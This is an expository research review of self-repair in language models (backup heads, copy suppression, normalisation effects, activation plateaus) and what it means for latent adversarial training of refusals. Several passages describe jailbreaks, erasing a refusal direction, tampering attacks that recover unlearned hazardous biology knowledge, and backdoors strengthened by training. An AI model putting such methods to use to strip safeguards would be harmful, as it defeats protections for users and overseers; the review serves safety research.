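# Compensatory computation and latent adversarial training: does self-repair protect language models or hide their weaknesses?

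## Background: internal damage, internal attacks and the question they raise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When a researcher switches off one part of the network in mid-calculation, later parts often change what they produce, so the output shifts by less than the missing part had contributed. Compensation is any change in later computation that reduces the effect of an internal disturbance on the output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of it after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They conceded that the name overstates the case, because on average the network still loses something.

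Compensation bears on safety because it may affect how developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Latent adversarial training (LAT) aims to make those refusals harder to break by disturbing the network's internals during training and rewarding good behaviour under the disturbance. The method is still developing, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient version. A network that already dampens internal disturbances may be well suited to LAT. It may also learn to behave well by dampening the disturbance late in its computation, while the weakness that the disturbance exposed remains.

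### How a transformer builds its output

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the model Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

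$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the attention output and $m^{l}$ is the MLP output. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

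Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each component added to a given logit by itself, which is called the component's direct effect. The sum also makes compensation possible. Each layer takes the running total as its input, so every layer after layer 10 receives what layer 10 added and can respond to it without a special channel.

Such responses occur even without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Some of what looks like a special response to damage may therefore be ordinary computation on unusual input.

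### Disturbing a network from inside

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative: zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. The total effect is the full change in the model's output when all later components are free to respond. It is often smaller than the lost direct effect, even though removing a component can also break whatever depends on it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention layer) that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, something later in the model has made up the other 0.3. They call this difference self-repair. An experimenter who looked only at the change in output would underestimate how much the head contributes.

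As Rushing and Nanda stress, ablation can put the network into internal states that no real text would produce, and the network's behaviour in those states may be weak evidence of what it does in normal use.

A latent perturbation leaves every component in place and adds a vector to the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. The vector can be random, or an optimiser can search for the one that does the most harm. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes training a model to give its original answer even when random vectors of a fixed size disturb selected layers. An optimised attack needs a size limit, because a large enough vector added near the last layer could force almost any output, which would reveal nothing about the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors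 in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) cap the vector's length at a value they chose by trying several.

Activation steering also adds a vector, but the experimenter chooses it to change the model's behaviour in a particular way, such as by pushing it towards a topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly relevant answer, with the steering still on. It recovered in this explicit way in 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in under 1%.

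The text already written can also trigger the restart, so not all of that recovery happens between layers. When an unsteered model was given an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. Whatever the mechanism, resistance to steering would hinder both attackers and developers who steer a model to make it safer.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and adversarial training

A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get an answer the model would normally refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

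Oddly, three of the five larger models in that average gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes, including real robustness, errors by the automated judges, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside it. Counting refusals is not enough to tell which of these is right.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between papers. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if the judge errs more often on responses to one attack than to another, the two attacks can be ranked in the wrong order. Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly reports success on 5% of failed attempts, the probability that it reports at least one success in twenty independent failed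 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The test requests can also be faulty, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises evaluations whose supposedly harmful requests are not really harmful. Comparisons within a single study that uses one judge and one set of requests are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons across studies.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for inputs that make the model fail and train it to respond properly to them. This works best against attacks that resemble the ones in training. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this limitation to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which they think mostly suppresses an unwanted capability without removing it. In latent adversarial training (LAT), developers attack the model's activations instead of its prompt, hoping to reach the capability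 more directly.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in activation space that separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. Erasing this refusal direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although pushing along any of them raises the refusal rate in much the same way. If a safeguard depends so heavily on one direction, it matters whether the rest of the network can compensate for its loss.

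### What the attacker can change

Whether a safeguard holds depends on what the attacker controls. The most limited attacker controls only the prompt, as an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot does. Maple and colleagues test this case.

A stronger attacker can alter the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set in training). The attacker must either run the model themselves or have unusual access to someone else's system. Attackers who can change the weights are stronger still, since they can retrain the model or edit it permanently.

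Access to weights is common because many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any external filter and fine-tune the safeguards away, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

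Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter its activations, and much of the literature calls both tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that assumes an attacker with full access, also groups them this way. A study of compensation needs to separate the two, because an attacker who perturbs activations leaves the later layers intact, so they can still respond, but an attacker who changes the weights can change the layers that compensate.

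Testing a model only with prompts can badly underestimate what attacks on its internals can recover. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained models to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge and then tried to recover it. With the unlearning method that scored best overall, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, which would suggest the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

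Che and colleagues argue that the worst behaviour found by testing prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, since nobody can search all possible prompts. They recommend testing models as engineers test buildings, under loads heavier than normal use would bring. On this view, attacking a model's activations or weights is informative even if its users will only ever type prompts.

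### Two readings of a refusal that survives

Suppose a researcher disturbs the middle layers of a safety-trained model, and the model still refuses a harmful request. One interpretation is that the safeguard is robust, either because refusal does not depend on the parts the researcher disturbed or because the network corrects such errors reliably enough that an attacker gains nothing by causing them.

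Alternatively, the disturbance may have disabled something that refusal needs, and a later layer may have restored the refusal. The weakness would then remain, and it would be exposed by a test that also disabled the later layer or pushed in a direction that layer does not correct.

The output is identical in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from the refusal alone. Training with LAT makes this problem worse because it scores a model on its final output. A model can score well either by changing how its middle layers handle a harmful request or by learning to cancel the disturbance in later layers. Safety training has backfired in a hidden way before. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger.

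Whether downstream correction counts as protection or concealment depends on the threat model. If an attacker can only write prompts, a correction that works every time is as good as any other safeguard. It protects much less against an attacker who can find and edit the correcting layer.

### Compensation, redundancy and normalisation

A behaviour can also survive damage without any component responding to it. If a model refuses whenever a refusal score exceeds 1, and two components each add 1.5 to that score, removing one lowers the score from 3 to 1.5. The model still refuses, even though the remaining component adds the same 1.5 as before. This is called redundancy, which means that several mechanisms can each produce the behaviour on their own.

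Compensation occurs when a later component changes its output because an earlier one is damaged. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a backup that adds nothing while the main component works normally and supplies the missing value when the main component fails. To distinguish compensation from redundancy, one has to measure the later components before and after removing the earlier one. McGrath and colleagues did this and found attention layers whose direct effect grew after an earlier layer was removed.

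Normalisation produces a third effect that is easily mistaken for repair. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor falls by about 2%, the rescaling alone adds roughly 0.3. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would then lower the logit by only about 0.2, even if no later component changed its output. These are the same figures as in Rushing and Nanda's example of self-repair.

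Researchers disagree about how much apparent repair comes from this arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda suggest it could be 30%, but warn that the figure is rough. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% to it in their own experiments. Some of the gap may come from a difference in method. Ahmad and colleagues mainly replaced a component's activation with its value on an opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way removing the component does.

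Ahmad and colleagues also question whether compensation is a reaction to damage, arguing that the later components were already counteracting the earlier one before it was removed. Rushing and Nanda had described the basic pattern, in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though no new component has switched on.

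The evidence for this account comes from one true-or-false task in four mid-sized models and a well-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2, so it may not cover every case. Where it does apply, a model's survival of damage is weaker evidence that the model is protected. A backup that switches on can replace a lost safeguard, but a counterweight replaces nothing. The component's net contribution was only $0.3x$ to begin with, and removing the component removes all of that contribution.

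## Experiments that remove a component and measure the repair

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair while trying to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

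Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Some mark that John appears twice, others turn attention away from John, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name into the output. The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The gap shrank by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour John, the wrong answer.

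Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to this circuit and added a causal test. In their version, removing the name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%), while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does support the answer. This further drop is smaller than the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct effect, possibly because other components compensate when the backups cannot.

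The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. They then removed each trio and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance increased. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the matched trios were removed.

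### Copy suppression

The same circuit contains two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. This mechanism, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

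Copy suppression can lead to self-repair without any head taking over the function of the removed heads. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two copy-suppressing heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head's direct effect changed after the knockout, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total repair.

The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. It is unclear what triggers the change. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents the predicted name from the signal the name movers send to the backups, but most of the backups responded much as before, so something else in that signal must affect them.

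### The Hydra effect in a larger model

This behaviour could be peculiar to one circuit in a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. One typical prompt mentions Honus Wagner, a baseball player, and ends just before the name of his sport.

For every prompt and layer, the researchers compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. A single replacement gives a noisy result, so they used 15 alternative prompts each time.

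For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example of the Hydra effect in its strict sense, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

The late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model, they tend to lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less after the attention layer that had promoted the token was removed.

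McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later layers and found that, at middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The repair was incomplete on average at every layer after the thirteenth. Attention layers contributed much of the repair when the damage came early, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs that erased less. The loss and the repair were also most closely related at layer 23, where one explained 92% of the variation in the other.

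Much of the repair after damage late in the model therefore comes from weaker opposition by other components, so the 70% does not measure how much of a lost function the model can replace.

### Measuring repair head by head

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on the kind of text that models train on. They define self-repair as

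$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. In their example $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If a helpful head's removal gives a negative result, later components have made the damage worse, and Rushing and Nanda treat that as breakage.

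Researchers resample-ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B, a small open model, across one million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. In every model, removing many of the later heads reduced performance less than those heads' direct effects would suggest, though it usually still reduced it somewhat.

The averages hide wide variation. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. Removing the same head could trigger almost no repair on one token and, on another, more repair than the head's whole direct effect, so that the model did better without it. For one head with large direct effects, the size of those effects had no clear relation to how much removing it hurt the model's performance. They had hoped that removing single heads would give cleaner results than removing layers, but it did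 not. They concluded that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fits the data.

Ahmad and colleagues think the method itself causes some of this noise. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on some other text, which may weaken, cancel or even reverse its signal. If later components respond in proportion, the measured repair will vary with the text sampled.

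To test for proportionality, Ahmad and colleagues used matched pairs of true and false statements. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. The researchers shifted those neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its partner, and recorded how 81 later components responded. A backup that stays off until it is needed should produce a flat line followed by a bend. For 68 of the 81, the response was close to a straight line. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at two settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

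Sixteen of those 68 components moved in the same direction as the damaged neurons and so added to the loss, while the other 52 counteracted it. The ratio depends on how the researchers chose the 81, but the results show that a network can repair and amplify the same damage at once.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this account better than their name suggests. They already had a direct effect of 0.57 before any damage, and Gong and colleagues found that their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed. They seem to always do less when the name movers do more, rather than becoming active only after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this account on ordinary text, so we don't yet know whether it explains the noise there.

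### Repair from normalisation and attention weights

Some repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Rushing and Nanda derive the contribution of LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the logits, for a head in the last layer whose output goes straight into the final residual stream. Let $r$ be that stream, $S$ the number that LayerNorm divides it by, and $w$ the direction that represents the correct token. Then

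$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot w}{S}$$

Replacing the head's output changes the stream by some vector $\Delta h$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$:

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h) \cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right), \qquad \Delta\text{DE} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot w}{S}$$

Subtracting the original logit gives the change that an experimenter sees:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

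Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ as well leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The repair is positive whenever the divisor shrinks and the remaining logit is positive. Its size depends mainly on the model's confidence and hardly at all on the head's contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.1. When the head is removed, LayerNorm adds back about 0.3, three times what the head supplied, so the logit rises. This would explain at least some of the overshooting.

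The divisor usually shrinks when a head is removed, because the head's output is part of the stream and often points the same way as the rest of it. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on every token when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% with resample ablation, which puts a new vector in its place. They therefore advise against using zeros and suggest holding the divisor fixed during ablations.

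Their estimate of about 30% for LayerNorm is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the total repair, and it covers only those top 2% of tokens. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw values were too extreme to use. Capping can raise the average. For example, shares of −100% and +100% average 0%, but they average 50% once the negative share is set to zero. Rushing and Nanda say the figure might partly mean that LayerNorm's repair exceeds the head's entire direct effect in 30% of cases.

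Normalisation does not explain the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The apparent growth of other heads disappeared on average, which made the backups easier to pick out.

Attention has a similar built-in effect. An attention head divides a fixed total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, so suppressing one token's score moves its weight to the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other token, so the output stays at 1 unless both are suppressed.

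The gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, also misses this. Raising one token's score increases its weight and reduces the other token's weight by the same amount, so the two changes cancel if both tokens carry the same information. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient can be close to zero for a score that strongly influences the output. They report this effect in all the models they examined, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

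### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced anti-erasure, their term for the easing of erasure, to individual neurons. They removed a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose direct effect had risen the most. Before the removal, that neuron usually pushed the correct token down, and afterwards it pushed less.

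A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of cases a single one restored at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied across tokens. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

Looking only at the strongest neurons gives a partial picture, however. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons shift a little after an ablation, some up and some down, and that these shifts largely cancel. With thousands of neurons shifting, the size of the largest upward shift on any token is partly due to chance.

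A negative direct effect is also weak evidence of erasure by itself. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined tokens that a model had considered and then rejected, and found thousands of components suppressing them. Components suppressed randomly chosen tokens in much the same way, so the paper treats this suppression as a feature of every prediction, not specific to rejected tokens. The evidence for the anti-erasure neurons is stronger, because their opposition weakens when the upstream head is removed.

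### Why networks repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout but shows the Hydra effect, so dropout cannot be necessary. It may still have contributed in GPT-2, although that model lacks the correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe.

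No one removes layers from a model in normal use, so the ability to work without them looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate. They call this conjecture, and none of these studies has tested it.

Repair could instead be a side effect of a mechanism that is useful for another reason. Copy suppression, for example, normally stops the model from repeating words too confidently. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most of its other heads make it more overconfident. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds about part of it after finding the role of LayerNorm.

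They also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream at each layer holds a provisional prediction of the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can make the same correction. The first head to receive the cue makes it and also signals that it has been made, which keeps the later heads inactive. If the first head is removed, the cue is still present and a later head responds to it, without any part of the network having to detect the damage.

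Some evidence fits this view. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started copying names. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers also added one head's output back into its input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added, as would happen if the output signaled that the job was already done.

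Other evidence does not fit the hypothesis. Some heads did more in response to their own output. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, did not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. Many known circuits also depend on specialised heads working in a fixed order, which is hard to reconcile with a series of interchangeable heads. The hypothesis probably describes only some heads.

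Why repair happens matters for safety. If training rewarded networks for surviving broken parts, we might expect repair to extend to many behaviours, perhaps including refusal. But if repair is a by-product of copy suppression and shared cues, it will cover only damage that involves them, and we have no particular reason to expect it to protect a safeguard.

### Ablation understates what a component does

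A researcher who removed the three name movers and saw a 5% drop could easily conclude that they hardly matter. The same error can occur with much larger and newer models. Compensation and redundancy can also preserve wrong answers as readily as correct ones. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen-2.5-72B gets the sign of a mathematical answer wrong. The attention head that seemed to contribute most to the wrong sign had a direct effect of 0.36, but ablating it changed the wrong sign's lead by only 0.17 and flipped none of 147 answers. Removing the whole attention layer did not correct the sign either.

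Direct effects can also understate a component's importance, so neither direct effects nor the effects of removal are enough alone. In the same study, some late heads of a Gemma model had no direct effect on the sign, but removing them changed the outcome because they act through later MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Mistakes are most likely in borderline cases.

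That reassurance does not apply to the backups themselves. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Finding such a backup requires removing the main component first, then checking which other components have become important. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

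Finding backups this way in other models is harder. Gong and colleagues applied their method to induction heads in eight models from six families. The heads it selected restored more of the behaviour than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but more than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Removing heads one at a time to find those behind a model's refusals can likewise miss heads whose work others can do.

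### From average damage to chosen damage

The central measurements of self-repair come from older base models, which had no safety training. The experimenters mostly removed one component at a time, by replacing its output with its output on arbitrary text, and measured the effect on the model's next-token prediction. Ahmad and colleagues extended the work to newer models trained to follow instructions, but only for true-or-false verdicts. None of these experiments measured refusal or searched for the damage that a model repairs worst.

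That search could give a very different answer. Wang and colleagues ran one for another purpose, to check whether their 26 heads fully explained the behaviour. They knocked out further sets of heads and compared what remained of the circuit with what remained of the whole model. The two stayed close when the sets were random or were whole classes of heads. When they chose heads one by one to widen the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap between the names. This search tested their explanation rather than the model's accuracy, but it found a large failure that the random tests had missed.

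A small change to the prompt could also make the model answer wrongly, with no change to its internals. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers had barely affected its answers, but with the extra sentence it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The backups were intact, but they probably depend on the same information about which name is repeated, which the extra sentence had corrupted.

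## Experiments that perturb activations and watch the later layers

Removing a component disturbs the network by whatever that component contributed. With a latent perturbation, researchers can choose the size and direction of the disturbance, so they can test how large it must be before the output changes and whether that threshold depends on direction. Both matter for latent adversarial training, in which the developers limit the size of the perturbation and an optimiser picks its direction.

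Much of the compensation in these experiments looks like error correction, in which later layers move a slightly displaced activation back towards its usual region. The experiments also show what the later layers fail to correct.

### Flat regions around normal activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how far an activation in GPT-2 small can be moved before the model's output changes much, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran the model on ten-token snippets of web text, took the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, and rotated that vector towards a random direction. Rotation leaves the vector's length unchanged, so any effect must come from the change in direction. They then ran the remaining layers on the rotated vector and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones.

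The probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when the vector had moved by roughly two-thirds of its own length. Researchers call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. There was no plateau when the starting point was a vector of random numbers.

Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, and a reader soon offered one. The reader argued that many inputs with nearly the same meaning produce slightly different activations, and a good model has to treat them alike, so any good model should have plateaus. Heimersheim replied that something must still correct the differences, though it need not be the mechanism he had in mind. If the reader is right, plateaus exist because ordinary text varies a little, and we have no reason to expect them to cover changes in activations that ordinary text never causes.

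A rotation towards a random direction usually leads nowhere in particular. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved from one real activation to another. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, recorded the activation after the first layer for each ($A$ and $B$), and fed the later layers a blend of the two:

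$$A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The small model Qwen2-0.5B continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate throughout. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations lie in stable regions, that similar prompts tend to share a region, and that the output changes sharply at the borders.

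These regions form during training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. As training went on, the curve developed flat ends and a steep middle. The middle was steeper in larger models, across two sizes of OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three sizes of Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion). They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

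With a steeper border, a model will look very stable under small perturbations, but that stability is weak evidence of how it will respond to slightly larger ones. Gradient-based attacks also have little gradient to follow in a flat region, so a failed attack may reflect gradient masking.

### Which parts do the correcting

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They blended two activations as Janiak and colleagues had done, but recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the flat parts a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

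Small corrections add up over many layers, so the same perturbation can be harmless early in a network and damaging near the end. As an illustration, if each layer removed 10% of a displacement, 20 layers would leave about 12% of it ($0.9^{20}$), while two layers would leave 81%.

To find out which parts of the model produced the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the attention outputs at their average over the path from one activation to the other. This hardly changed the plateaus, but they vanished when the MLP outputs were frozen instead.

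Normalisation seems to matter less here than it does for self-repair after ablation. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. But its developers made it by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so the MLPs may have learned to do what LayerNorm did.

MLPs also produce most of the correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in five of seven model families. They measured the cosine between the vectors that two neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average over about 100,000 tokens was around −0.2, which means that the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first adds if the two vectors are equally long.

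Two random vectors with 4,096 entries almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1, so a cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Like the stable regions, it came from training. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up and down, the next layer's opposition to it grew and shrank almost in proportion. This suggests that the next layer was responding to the earlier one, rather than both reacting to something else in the input. When they cancelled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer in many cases added something in the same direction as the cancelled contribution, partly making up for the loss.

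The correction is also selective. For each pair of layers, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the later layer would respond to a tiny push along the directions that made up most of the earlier layer's contribution. The later layer cancelled the push completely along some of these directions and strengthened it by about half along others. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate meanings and the next layer erases those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase the two that are wrong.

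Correction between neighbours cannot be the only cause of plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2 or the Phi models, but both families have plateaus or stable regions. Networks seem to have more than one way of damping a disturbance, so a test that finds one of them missing does not show that a model is unprotected.

The correction between neighbouring layers also has a limit, and began to weaken when Patrawala and colleagues amplified the earlier layer to between two and three times its normal strength. They suggest this may be why steering a model often takes very strong pushes, up to ten times the highest value a concept normally reaches. An attacker free to use perturbations of any size could overwhelm the correction in the same way, but one with a size limit has to find a direction that the network corrects poorly.

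### Correction is weaker along meaningful directions

The network carries information through changes in its activations, so it cannot correct every change. A model that cancelled all movement along its refusal direction would treat harmful and harmless requests alike. Useful correction would remove noise and leave meaningful signals intact.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Many researchers think models use superposition, which means they represent far more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, an active concept also produces a weak signal along the directions of other concepts. Hänni and colleagues predict that a network computing in superposition has to suppress this interference while preserving the concepts themselves.

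In a first attempt to test the prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations towards either another real activation or a random direction. The output changed sooner when they rotated towards another real activation. Two months later, Heimersheim added a note that he had become less confident in this result because much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

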